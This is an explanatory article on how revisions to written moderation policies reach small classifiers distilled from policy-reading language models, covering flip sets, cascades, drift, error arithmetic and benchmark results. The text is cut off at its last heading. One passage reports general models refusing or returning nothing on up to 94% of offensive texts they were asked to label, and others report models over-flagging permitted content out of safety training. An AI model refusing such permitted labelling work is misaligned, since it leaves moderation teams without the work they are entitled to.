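# How a change in written moderation policy reaches the small classifiers trained from a policy-reading model

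## How a policy-reading model and its small classifiers divide the work

Content moderation means checking posts on an online service against the service's rules and acting on those that break them, for example by removing them or sending them to a person for review. Services increasingly automate the checking, and one way to do this combines two kinds of model. A large language model labels a set of posts according to the written rules, then engineers train a small, fast classifier on those labels and use it on live traffic. The large model receives the text of the rules with every post, while the small classifier only applies patterns it learned from past labels. A change in the rules therefore has to reach the two models in different ways.

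### What a moderation policy contains

A platform's policy usually consists of several layers of documents. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Spotify, describes platform-wide principles at the top, policies for particular products below them, and detailed annotation guidelines at the bottom. Platforms revise these documents regularly, for instance when a new type of content or an unforeseen edge case appears.

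Most of the labelling depends on the detailed layer. In *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* (2024), Dave Willner and Samidh Chakrabarti, who had led moderation and civic-integrity teams at OpenAI and Meta, present a sample hate-speech policy written for a language model. The policy first defines its terms, listing religion, race and disability as protected characteristics and profession and political party as unprotected ones. It then sets out categories of differing severity, each listing what it excludes before what it includes. Under these rules, a threat of violence against members of a religion falls into the most severe category of hate speech. The same threat against members of a political party does not, although a separate policy on threats might still forbid it. Moving religion or political party to the other list would change the correct label for every such threat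 against its members.

### What the labeler takes in and returns

A policy-reading labeler is a large language model that receives the written policy together with an item and returns a label under that policy. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) puts this formally. The input *q* joins a task instruction, the policy *P* and the content *C*, and the model estimates

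p = P_θ(y = 1 | q),

the probability that *C* violates *P*, where θ stands for the model's learned weights. The output there has three parts: a label, the probability attached to it, and the model's written reasoning. Since *P* belongs to the input, an operator can replace it and leave θ alone.

One example is gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of policy-reading models that OpenAI released in October 2025 for anyone to download and run. OpenAI prepared the *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* with ROOST, an organisation for open safety tools. In the guide's setup, the operator puts the policy in the system message, which holds standing instructions, and the post in the user message. The guide recommends a policy in four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for violating and permitted content, and short examples of borderline content. The model can answer with just a 0 or 1, or with a structured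 record that gives the number of the broken rule and a one-sentence justification. Early testing favoured policies of 400 to 600 tokens (words or fragments of words), though the models give reasonable output with policies of about 10,000.

In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) released a labeler with 9 billion parameters that runs on a single consumer graphics card. It is still more than a hundred times the size of the classifiers that often handle the high-volume work.

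### How the small classifier learns from the labels

A distilled classifier is a small model trained to reproduce the labeler's outputs. In this technique, called knowledge distillation, the stronger model is the "teacher" and the smaller one is the "student." *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) documents the whole process for prompts sent to chatbots. The teacher, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, applied its own fixed list of hazards rather than a platform's policy, but the steps would be the same with either.

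The team collected about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets. The teacher labelled them at 3.4 a second on a modest graphics card, which took 7.9 hours. The team mapped the answers onto seven categories of harm and trained students of several designs to predict them. These were hard labels: a category either applied to a prompt or did not, and the teacher's degree of confidence played no part. For each category a student produces a score *s* between 0 and 1, and training reduces the binary cross-entropy,

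L = −[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)],

where *y* is the teacher's label. If the teacher marked a violation and the student scores it 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; at a score of 0.1 it is 2.3. Over many examples the student's weights shift towards whatever separates the teacher's positives from its negatives.

Violations are scarcer than harmless items, so the team also gave examples of violations extra weight. This mattered more than anything else they tested. Without it, their cheapest neural student caught 26.0% of harmful prompts, down from 48.7%.

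Other training methods keep the teacher's scores. The objective in *HarmAug* (2024) combines binary cross-entropy on the labels with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Hard labels remove the difference between a post the teacher scored 0.55 and one it scored 0.99, but a student trained this way can learn it.

The trained classifier uses a decision threshold to turn its score into a verdict. Cruz Filho and colleagues used 0.5 throughout. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses, and operators can change the threshold without retraining the classifier.

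To check whether this works, a team needs a gold set, a small set of items labelled by policy experts and kept out of training. Cruz Filho and colleagues took the labels for their 6,361 test items from existing benchmarks and did not use the teacher to label them, so that the test would measure correctness rather than agreement with the teacher. On the whole set, a student with half a billion parameters caught 70.8% of harmful prompts, against 73.6% for the teacher, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless ones, against 4.8%. The teacher was better at naming the right category on the cleanest part of the test. Students also learn the teacher's errors unless someone corrects them. The team had to overrule the teacher on 1,711 rows of synthetic personal data, a category it tended to miss.

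### OpenAI's workflow of 2023 and its Safety Reasoner

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (August 2023) is an early public statement of the idea. Experts write a policy, then choose and label a small number of examples to form the gold set. GPT-4, then the company's leading model, reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' labels. Where the labels differ, the experts ask the model for its reasoning, look for the ambiguity in the wording and edit the policy. They repeat the labelling and editing until they are satisfied. The platform can then use the model's predictions to fine-tune a much smaller model that can handle large volumes of content.

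OpenAI claimed that this cut the cycle of policy changes from months to hours. The claim fits the loop of reading, labelling and editing. The small model comes in only as an optional last step, and collecting its training labels, retraining it and releasing it again take additional time.

By October 2025 OpenAI had such a system in production. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes Safety Reasoner, an internal tool whose openly released counterpart is gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its judgments under a policy matched those of human experts. OpenAI says it can now update a policy in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. It often launches a new model under strict rules, uses a lot of compute to apply them, and adjusts them as it learns what the risks are. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much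 as 16% of total compute.

The same account contrasts this with traditional classifiers, which learn from thousands of examples that people have sorted under a policy. Such a classifier is never given the policy text. It infers the rule from what the items marked unsafe have in common, so a change of policy requires retraining. Palla and colleagues, who have human annotators in mind, add that relabelling old examples when guidelines change is often impractical. A policy-reading model makes relabelling far cheaper, but somebody still has to run it over the stored items.

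### Why platforms keep small classifiers at all

OpenAI does not send every post to Safety Reasoner, although that would be the simplest way to use a model that can read the rules directly. The company lists the time and compute required as one of two limits of gpt-oss-safeguard. In January 2024, Willner and Chakrabarti judged general-purpose language models too expensive per item and too slow for real-time moderation. Prices have changed since then, but large models still cost far more than small ones. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) reports that a million requests cost $5.73 to $10.44 with small fine-tuned models and $276 to $1,272 with prompted large ones. Those figures are for general text classification, and a prompt containing a long policy would probably cost more.

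A text service with a million posts a day could perhaps afford a bill of that size. Delay may be a bigger problem, though the evidence varies with the large model used. Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *GLiNER Guard*, timed single requests on the same type of data-centre chip. Their small encoder, a model that scores a text in one pass without writing anything, took 0.019 seconds. WildGuard, a moderation model with 7 billion parameters, took 0.744 seconds, but YuFeng-XGuard, with 8 billion parameters, took only 0.051.

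The other limit OpenAI states is that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard when it reasons directly from the policy. OpenAI suggests a dedicated classifier for the more complex risks. Similarly, in a study of smaller systems, *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) found that an encoder trained on labels alone matched a reasoning model built on a much larger base, though Na notes that current benchmarks may be too easy to reward reasoning. A distilled classifier still might not beat its own teacher, because OpenAI's comparison assumes high-quality labels, and the quality of a teacher's labels is limited by how well it understands the policy.

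### Two kinds of cascade

Most platforms that use both models arrange them in a cascade, in which a first stage that needs little compute handles most items and escalates, or passes on, some of them to a stage that needs more. Cascades differ in what the first stage is allowed to decide.

In a deciding cascade, the small model decides every item it is sure about and escalates the doubtful ones to the large model. *SafeChat*, by Bruna Pereira, an engineer at the delivery company DoorDash, describes such a system for chat messages, in which fast internal models handle the obvious cases and a language model scores the nuanced ones. Minko and colleagues measured the trade-off between accuracy and use of the large model on PolyGuard, a multilingual benchmark, with YuFeng-XGuard as the second stage. Their small model, an encoder, was not distilled from YuFeng-XGuard, but the routing works as it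 would with a distilled classifier. When they escalated every item on which the encoder's confidence fell below 0.95, 43% of the prompts went to the large model. The F1 score, which balances missed violations against false alarms, rose from 66.2 for the encoder alone to 77.4, while the large model alone scored 85.8. The remaining shortfall comes entirely from items on which the encoder was confident, since the large model decided all the others.

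In a selecting cascade, the first stage only chooses which items the large model will read. OpenAI works this way in biology and self-harm. Small classifiers tuned for high recall, meaning that they miss little but raise many false alarms, pick out content on the topic, and Safety Reasoner then judges it against the detailed policy. The classifiers don't decide whether a text violates the policy, which matters when the policy changes. TikTok divides the work the same way for video. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage that compares each new video with a bank of known high-risk ones. It removed 97.5% of traffic before the large model, and the whole system cost 1.5% of what full deployment would have. Google reduces the large model's load in a different way. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024)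 describes a system that groups similar ads, has a language model review one from each group and copies its decision to the rest, which reduced the number of reviews more than a thousandfold.

When the first stage wrongly flags a harmless post, the consequence depends on the design. If the first stage only selects posts for the large model to review, the mistake wastes one call to that model, which can then clear the post. If the first stage can decide on its own, a confident mistake takes the post down. In either design, a violation gets through when the first stage confidently classifies it as harmless, and Wang and colleagues name such misses as a remaining risk of their system.

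### An invented platform for the calculations

Platforms seldom publish the figures needed to follow a policy change from start to finish, so the calculations here use an invented platform. It receives 1,000,000 posts a day, of which 10,000 violate version 1 of its policy. Its distilled classifier was trained on 500,000 items that the labeler marked under the same version, 50,000 of them as violations.

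Violations make up 1% of the traffic but 10% of the training set. A random sample of half a million posts would contain only about 5,000 violations, so the platform must have searched for likely violations when it built the set. A share measured on the training data can therefore differ a good deal from the same share in traffic.

The low rate of violations also affects where the threshold should be set. If the classifier performed exactly as the half-billion-parameter student of Cruz Filho and colleagues did on their test, it would catch 7,080 of the day's violations and wrongly flag 37,620 of the 990,000 permitted posts, so about five flags in six would be mistaken. It would probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary posts, because many of the harmless test prompts were chosen because they resemble violations. Even so, to keep wrongful removals under 1,000 a day, a classifier that decides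 alone could flag at most about one permitted post in a thousand. If it only selected posts for the labeler to review, and passed on 2.5% of traffic as TikTok's first stage does, the labeler would read 25,000 posts a day.

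## What a policy revision changes

A policy revision is a change in the written rules meant to change the labels of at least some content. The size of the edit is a poor guide to its effect. A platform can rewrite several pages and leave almost every post with the label it had, while a single new exemption can reverse the labels of thousands of posts a day. A team updating a classifier needs to know which posts change label and how common they are.

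### The flip set and the flip rate

It helps to treat a policy as a function *f* that assigns a label to every item *x*. If *f₁* is version 1 of the policy and *f₂* is version 2, the flip set is

F = {x : f₁(x) ≠ f₂(x)},

the items whose correct label differs between the two versions. A stored label for one of these items was correct when the labeler produced it and is now stale.

The wording of a policy rarely settles every case, so "correct" here means the label that the platform's policy experts would agree on. Pinterest measures the flip set by having specialists relabel its existing gold set under the new guidelines, which gives each item two expert labels (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026, *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*). The comparison, which the company calls the "policy delta", shows how many items move in each direction before anyone changes a model. Some of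 the differences will be noise, because experts don't always repeat their own judgments. A team could estimate this noise by having the experts also relabel part of the set under the old guidelines.

The flip rate is the share of a set of items that lies in the flip set, and it depends heavily on which items are measured. Suppose the invented platform exempts 2,000 of its 10,000 daily violations. The flip rate in its daily traffic of 1,000,000 items is then 0.2%. If the exemption also covers a fifth of the 50,000 violations in the training set, 10,000 of the 500,000 stored labels are stale, and the flip rate is 2%. In a gold set split evenly between violations and permitted posts, exempting a fifth of the violations would give a flip rate of 10%.

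A new ban affects the training set differently. If it turns 2,000 permitted posts a day into violations, the flip rate in traffic is again 0.2%. If the training set's 450,000 permitted items were a random sample of permitted posts, only about 910 of them would flip, or 0.18% of the whole set. The real number would probably be higher, because a platform that searches for likely violations also collects many borderline posts.

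The flip rate in live traffic determines how many decisions go wrong each day, and the flip rate in the training data determines how many stored labels need correcting. Gold sets can't supply either figure directly. Tian and colleagues deliberately oversample rare content and edge cases, so their flip rate would need reweighting before it described Pinterest's traffic. The same limitation applies to benchmarks. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a revision changed 20% of the labels in a benchmark from the social network Xiaohongshu.

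### Kinds of revision

In *Content Moderation for Evolving Policies using Binary Question Answering*, Mullick, Bhambhani and colleagues at LinkedIn (2023) split a policy into two parts, P = (T, D), where *T* is a set of themes and *D* is the logic that combines them. In their example, a post is commercial spam if it violates any theme. The first version of the policy has themes for human body parts, recreational drugs and cryptocurrency. The update drops cryptocurrency and adds prescription drugs and supplements.

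Dropping a theme, or adding an exemption to one, narrows the policy, so posts that were violations become permitted. Adding a theme widens the policy. This update does both. Posts selling organs or cannabis are spam under either version, so they stay outside the flip set.

On 7 January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and Threads, rewrote its hate-speech rules and renamed them "hateful conduct" (Schneider, 2025, *Meta removes many hate speech protections*). According to the change log of Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, the old text banned insults about mental health when they targeted people for a protected characteristic such as religion or sexual orientation. The new text still bans allegations of mental illness but exempts those based on gender or sexual orientation. It also allows users to argue for limits on which jobs women may hold in the military, the police and teaching.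 Blackface and Holocaust denial remained banned (Fortune, 2025), so posts containing them are outside the flip set, the posts whose correct label changes with the policy.

The same revision moved some content between categories. Meta sorts attacks into tiers of severity, and the old text put a claim that all members of a group are thieves in Tier 1. The new text lists "basic criminality" among the insults in Tier 2. If the target is a religious group, the post is a violation before and after, so its label changes for a classifier that outputs the tier but not for one that outputs only "violation" or "permitted". If the target is immigrants, even the binary label appears to change from "violation" to "permitted", because the public text protects people on the basis of immigration status in Tier 1 but not in Tier 2.

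An earlier entry in Meta's log reduces three tiers to two. Calls for exclusion moved from Tier 3 to Tier 2, and slurs moved to Tier 1. When a platform merges two whole categories, a script can rename the stored labels without anyone reviewing the posts again. Splitting a category is harder, because the old label doesn't record which new category each post belongs in.

If a revision adds a category, a distilled classifier would need a new output for it as well as new labels. If the platform previously permitted content in that category, the addition also widens the policy.

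Some revisions change only how a rule is enforced. Meta announced in January that it would rely more on user reports before acting on posts with less severe violations, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). These posts still break the rules, so their labels don't change and the classifier needs no retraining. Only the part of the system that turns verdicts into actions has to change.

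Finally, platforms reword policies without meaning to change any label, though such edits are not strictly revisions. In January 2025 Meta moved its ban on comparing Black people to farm equipment from a list about dehumanising objects to one about harmful stereotypes. It also removed "primitives" from its examples of subhuman comparisons, but that list is open-ended, so comparing people to primitives may well still be banned. Readers can mistake such edits for changes of substance. A commentary in Tech Policy Press presented the exemption for groups described as violent or sexual criminals as a change, but Meta's previous text already contained it in clumsier wording.

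Comparing two texts therefore gives only a list of candidates for the flip set. Outsiders face another obstacle because, as The Independent pointed out, Meta's public document only summarises the far more detailed rules its moderators apply. A line can disappear from the summary while the internal rule stays in force.

### Changes that resemble a revision

In the first quarter of 2025, Meta acted on less content across several policy areas. Meta attributes the fall partly to its efforts to make fewer mistakes, so its new hateful-conduct rules may not fully explain it. It had raised the thresholds of its automated systems and turned off those that erred too often. A bug also reduced its action against organised hate on Facebook, while changes to its detection technology increased its action against spam on Instagram. The prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07%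 to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributes to a spike in sharing in March.

Research on learning from changing data, where such shifts go by the name of concept drift, provides a way to separate these causes. The joint distribution of items and labels factors into two parts,

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x),

where *p(x)* describes what users post and *p(y | x)* describes which label is correct for a given post. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) calls a change in *p(x)* alone virtual drift, and a change in *p(y | x)* with *p(x)* fixed real concept drift.

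A policy revision is real drift confined to the flip set, the posts whose correct labels it changes. On the day of adoption, users post much the same things as the day before, but some of those posts now have a different correct label. The spike in bullying was virtual drift, because the mix of posts changed while the rules for labeling them stayed the same. Replacing the labeler or moving the classifier's threshold is neither kind of drift, because it changes only the system's verdicts.

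After virtual drift, the old labels are still correct, though there may be too few examples of the new kind of post. A policy revision makes some old labels wrong, so adding new examples without removing or correcting those labels would teach the classifier two contradictory rules. This is why *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) associates severe real drift with forgetting past knowledge as well as relearning.

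A rise in violations could come from worse posts or from a wider ban, and a platform can't tell which by counting violations. *Passive learning to address nonstationarity in virtual flow metering applications* (2022), a paper on estimating flow from other measurements, demonstrates the general problem with a small simulated process. One couldn't tell from the outputs alone whether the inputs had shifted or the relation between input and output had changed.

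The comparison with concept drift is limited because a platform that revises its own policy knows the date of the change and has both texts, whereas *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) defines concept drift as an unforeseeable change and describes detecting it as inherently difficult. The platform only needs to find out which items the revision affects. Users may later respond by posting more of what the platform now allows, which changes *p(x)* as well and raises the flip rate in traffic, although the flip set stays the same.

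A team can find out which kind of change has occurred by holding everything else constant. Tian and colleagues compare two sets of expert labels on the same items to isolate the effect of a policy revision. They run the labeler on the newest items in the gold set to look for drift in content. They also rerun the same model and prompt on an old version of the gold set. Any significant change in quality on that rerun points to a fault in the system, such as a bug or randomness in the model's output.

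Comparing two models' labels for the same items under the same policy shows the effect of changing the model, which can be large. On Pinterest's gold set for adult content, with prompts tuned to balance misses against false alarms, the share of items flagged by Gemini 2.5 Pro was 18 percentage points higher than the share flagged by GPT-5. A platform that switched between them on the day it revised its policy would find it hard to tell whether the new model or the new policy had changed its labels.

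### When a clarification alters labels

Some edits are hard to classify even with these distinctions. Meta's rule on political exclusion already covered denying a group the right to political participation when the company added "arguing for incarceration" in January 2025. Suppose the invented platform makes the same edit and its policy team announces it as a clarification that changes nothing. Reviewers then start removing 500 posts a day that call for jailing the followers of some religion, a kind of post they had previously left up.

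Whether an edit is a revision depends on *f₁*, the label the experts would have agreed on before the edit. If the old gold set marks the posts that the edit prohibits as violations, the experts had always read the rule that way, so the flip set is empty and the reviewers had been making mistakes. If the gold set marks them as permitted, the policy changed, whatever the announcement called it. Asking the experts afterwards is less reliable, because they now know which answer the policy's editors wanted.

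The old gold set may contain no such posts, or the experts may have disagreed about them. In either case, *f₁* has no settled value for these posts, and the platform has to adopt a convention. Counting them in the flip set seems safer, since somebody will have to check their stored labels anyway.

### The error of a classifier that nobody has retrained

If a distilled classifier's verdicts don't change, its error rate under the new policy is determined by its old errors and the flip set *F*. Let *h* be a classifier with two outputs, "violation" and "permitted", and let *E* be the set of items it misclassified under version 1. Its old error rate is e₁ = P(E), and the flip rate is r = P(F), both measured on the same traffic.

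Outside the flip set the correct labels are unchanged, so the classifier makes the same mistakes as before. These have probability e₁ − P(E ∩ F). Inside the flip set the correct label has switched to the only other option. The classifier is now wrong wherever it used to be right, with probability r − P(E ∩ F), and right wherever it used to be wrong. Adding the two gives the new error:

e₂ = e₁ + r − 2P(E ∩ F).

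Suppose the invented platform's classifier made 5,000 errors a day, and a policy revision reverses the correct label for 2,000 of a day's posts. The classifier had been getting 600 of those posts wrong, and its answers on them are now right. Its answers on the other 1,400 are now wrong, so it makes 5,000 − 600 + 1,400 = 5,800 errors a day.

The overlap can range from zero to the smaller of *e₁* and *r*. If it exceeds half the flip rate, the revision lowers the classifier's error. This could happen when a platform bans a type of post that its classifier had already been flagging by mistake. Revisions often concern borderline content, where classifiers tend to do worse, so the overlap is probably larger than chance would produce.

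The formula also gives the same current error count whether the platform's clarification changed the policy or only restated it. Suppose the classifier lets all 500 of the disputed posts through and makes 5,000 errors on everything else. If the clarification made those posts violations, they belong to the flip set, and the new total is 5,000 + 500 = 5,500. If they were violations all along, no labels flipped and the total was already 5,500.

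With three or more labels, the formula gives only a lower bound. A post that the classifier mislabeled under version 1 may get a third label under version 2, and the classifier is then still wrong.

### Why accuracy hides the damage

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, or 1 − e₂ here. Moderation teams also use precision, the share of flagged posts that are violations, and recall, the share of violations that the classifier flags. The difference between these measures is easiest to see with a classifier that was perfect under version 1. Both before and after the revision, it flags exactly the 10,000 posts a day that violate the old policy.

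| Revision | Violations under version 2 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Missed violations | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 violations become exempt | 8,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 99.8% | 80% | 100% |
| 2,000 further posts become violations | 12,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 99.8% | 100% | 83.3% |
| Both at once | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 99.6% | 80% | 80% |

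The exemption leaves one flag in five wrong, and the new ban leaves one violation in six undetected. Accuracy is 99.8% in both cases, so it doesn't show how large the problem is or whether the classifier is flagging too much or too little. When both changes come at once, there are still 10,000 violations and 10,000 flags, so a team that watched only accuracy and the daily number of flags would have little reason to suspect a problem.

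Accuracy barely moves because nearly all posts are permitted. A classifier that flagged nothing would score 99.2% after the exemption. The rarer violations are, the less accuracy changes. If a classifier was perfect under the old policy and a share *a* of violations becomes exempt, its precision falls to 1 − *a* however rare violations are, while its accuracy falls only to 1 − *aπ*, where *π* is the share of traffic that violated the old policy. If *π* is 0.08%, the upper end of Meta's range for bullying and harassment, exempting a fifth of violations would leave accuracy at 99.984% and precision at 80%.

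Mullick and colleagues reject accuracy for this reason and report recall at the threshold where precision is 95%. To simulate a revision that widens a spam policy, they trained ordinary binary classifiers on the existing themes and tested them on newly banned ones. Average recall was 11.4%, compared with 41.4% for classifiers trained and tested on the full range of themes. The two test sets contain different posts, so the gap is only a rough measure of the recall lost to the revision. Classifiers trained only on the existing themes still caught about one in nine newly banned posts, presumably because those posts resembled older kinds of spam. Flagging these posts would have been a false alarm under the old policy, so they belong to the overlap that the error formula subtracts twice.

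A classifier that was perfect under version 1 would score 0% on the flip set, the items whose correct label changed in the revision, even though its accuracy on all traffic would still be 99.8%.

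## Whether the large model really applies the new text

A team that puts a revised policy into the labeler's prompt expects the next label to follow the new rules. For that to happen, the model has to take in the whole text, its labels have to depend on that text, and the revision has to change the labels in the flip set and no others. Recent tests give some reason to doubt each condition.

### Taking in the whole policy

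Some models often give no label. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for moderation under changing rules, excluded two OpenAI models because they so often answered offensive texts with a refusal or with nothing. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, failed to label between 13% and 46% of the texts, depending on the rules in the prompt. The smaller, gpt-oss-20b, failed on about 94% under three of the four sets of rules. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard by fine-tuning these two models specifically to label content. The new versions may therefore refuse less often, but Dong and colleagues did not test them.

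Refusals are easier to count than cases where a model uses only part of the policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes a test in which two models applied the policy of the social network Bluesky, split into 177 rules, and had to cite the rules behind their decisions. Gemma4 never cited 50.3% of the rules, and qwen3.5 never cited 47.5%. Perhaps many of those rules applied to none of the test items, and the rules a model cites may not be the ones that determined its label. But when the researchers varied how much detail the instructions contained, 95–96% of each model's predictions stayed the same. That is reassuring if the extra detail only explains the rules, but many policy revisions consist of this kind of detail.

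Platforms also tend to enforce several policies at once. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test that gave each model several policies together. An item counted as correct only if the model's labels matched the gold set under every policy. OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner got 52.2% of items right, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b 46.3% and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b 43.6%. GPT-5 in its reasoning mode got 43.2%, and the two gpt-oss models without the extra training got about 32%.

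These figures look worse than they are, because each added policy is another chance to make a mistake. If a model is right under each policy with probability *a*, and its mistakes under different policies are independent, it gets all *k* labels right with probability

aᵏ.

If mistakes on different policies were independent, a score of 46.3% would correspond to 92.6% accuracy on each of ten policies, or 85.7% on each of five. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, and mistakes probably cluster on hard items, which would make the accuracy per policy lower than these estimates. Errors in the expert labels compound in the same way. If 1% of those labels were wrong, even a perfect labeler would score only about 90% on ten policies.

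On two public benchmarks that OpenAI scored with F1 instead, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b reached 82.9% and 79.3%. The texts differ too, so the strict scoring may not explain the whole gap. For a distilled classifier with a separate output for each policy, the accuracy per policy matters more than the all-or-nothing score, since each output is trained only on its own labels. OpenAI also kept the policies fixed during the test, so the result doesn't measure how well the models switch to a revised policy.

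### Following a change in the rules

GMP, short for Generalized Moderation Policy, tests the switch more directly. Dong and colleagues tagged 2,000 English texts with pairs of an action and a target, such as hate and nationality. They then wrote a set of rules for each of four imaginary services. Each set forbids certain pairs and allows everything else, so the correct label for a text can differ between services. For example, the rules for shopping reviews forbid general insults, while the rules for an esports chat allow them but forbid insults about gender and hate over religion or sexual orientation.

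Three language models proposed the reference labels, and human experts decided the cases on which all three disagreed. All three, DeepSeek-v3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, were also among the more than 20 models that Dong and colleagues tested, so their scores may be slightly flattering. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3 mini had the highest average F1. Detailed scores for six other models show how much the results depend on the rules:

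| Model | News comments | Esports chat | Shopping reviews | Coding forum | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

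Many of the mistakes were false alarms. DeepSeek-v3.1 had an average precision of 0.44, so more than half of the texts it flagged were permitted. One text claimed that a man is bad with people because he is a millennial. The esports rules allow prejudice about age, but DeepSeek-R1 flagged the text for prejudice against millennials. Dong and colleagues conclude that models often classify texts by how offensive the words sound, as their safety training taught them to, rather than by the rules in the prompt.

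The scores support this conclusion less firmly than the example does. By tag count, the shopping rules forbid more than twice as much of the material as the esports rules do, and precision falls when violations are rarer, even if the model behaves the same way. A labeler that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 30% of permitted texts has a precision of 0.75 when half the texts are violations and 0.43 when a fifth are. GPT-4.1's precision fell from 0.72 on shopping reviews to 0.51 on esports chat, and the lower rate of violations alone could explain a drop that large.

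A paired test avoids this problem. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, showed models the same image under two policies that require opposite labels and gave credit only when both answers were right. A model that never changed its label would score 0, and random guessing would score about 25. Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.6, GPT-5.4 45.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 18.8. GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a specialised moderation model, had an F1 of 59.2 but a paired score of 3.2, so its label for an image almost never changed with the policy. Each prompt combined seven policies, which made the task harder, though people still labelled 88–90% of the items correctly.

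Models respond much more reliably when a policy becomes more lenient throughout. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, asked five models whether the recorded actions of AI agents were safe under a written policy. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one on the same risks changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts. Of the 516 changes, all but one went from "unsafe" to "safe". The labels do depend on the text, but models follow a general loosening more reliably than an exemption for one kind of insult. Most of Meta's January 2025 revisions were narrower changes of this second kind.

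Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the average F1 of the six models in the table by only 0.03. Letting DeepSeek-v3.1 reason at length before answering raised its score under changing rules from 0.60 to 0.65, but it also raised the average response time from 10 seconds to 70. The same setting slightly lowered GLM-4.5's score. Training on opposing policies made a far larger difference. Song and colleagues raised the paired score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 4.8 to 72.1 by training it on images that one policy permits and another forbids. CoPE's developers also used contradictory policies in training. A platform that uses a general-purpose model as its labeler does not get this benefit.

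### Leaving the other labels alone

Revising a policy usually involves rewording or rearranging some passages without changing their meaning, and this alone can change the labels a model assigns. Palla and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on 2,115 playlist requests that users had typed into a music service. They kept the substance of the policy constant, varied its punctuation, length and layout, and ran each version five times. The model was most accurate with a version that had sections and bullet points, and least accurate with a wordy one. Converting the policy from plain text to a data format (XML, YAML or JSON) also affected accuracy.

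Two of the versions, one with altered punctuation and one with shorter phrasing, were almost equally accurate, at 78.90% and 78.97%, but they labelled some requests differently. Accuracy scores don't measure this disagreement. Two versions that each mislabel about 21% of items could make the same mistakes and never disagree, or make entirely different mistakes and disagree on about 42% of items.

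Language models also give varying answers to an identical prompt, so a fair test has to subtract that variation. Weng and colleagues ran each prompt three times unchanged, then rewrote the policy and had three annotators check that its meaning had stayed the same. For DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, moving exceptions out of the individual rules and into a section at the front had the largest effect, changing 9.1% and 6.4% of verdicts respectively beyond the normal variation. For Gemini 3 Flash, restructuring sentences had the largest effect, at 10.4%. GPT-5.6-sol, the only large model in the test, showed no changes beyond the normal variation.

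Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one had several times the effect of a cosmetic edit, so Weng and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that the models cannot tell cosmetic edits from real ones. Their results suggest that a larger labeler is safer here, though it costs more per item.

The researchers also added version numbers and review notes to the policy, as a platform might when revising it. This changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from "safe" to "unsafe". GPT-5.4-mini changed the most, but it also changed 6.8% of its verdicts when the prompt stayed the same, so the additions account for only part of its 10.5%.

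Small, older models can react far more strongly. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), rewording the instruction cut Llama-3.1-8B's false-alarm rate on one benchmark from 97% to 49%, while Qwen2.5-7B's barely changed. Even the model's described role can matter. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that prompts calling the model a "seasoned content safety specialist" consistently produced more "harmful" verdicts than prompts calling it a "senior AI safety evaluator".

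A revision can thus change labels outside the flip set, and because flip sets are small, even a low rate of stray changes can make up a large share of the total. Suppose the invented platform's exemption makes 10,000 of its 500,000 stored labels stale and the others are all correct. With the new text, the labeler corrects 90% of the stale labels and wrongly changes 1% of the rest. It makes 9,000 proper changes and 4,900 stray ones, so about a third of the changes are mistakes. In a day's traffic of 1,000,000 posts, where only 2,000 belong to the flip set, the same rates would produce 1,800 proper changes and 9,980 stray ones.

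### How the labeler's mistakes reach the classifier

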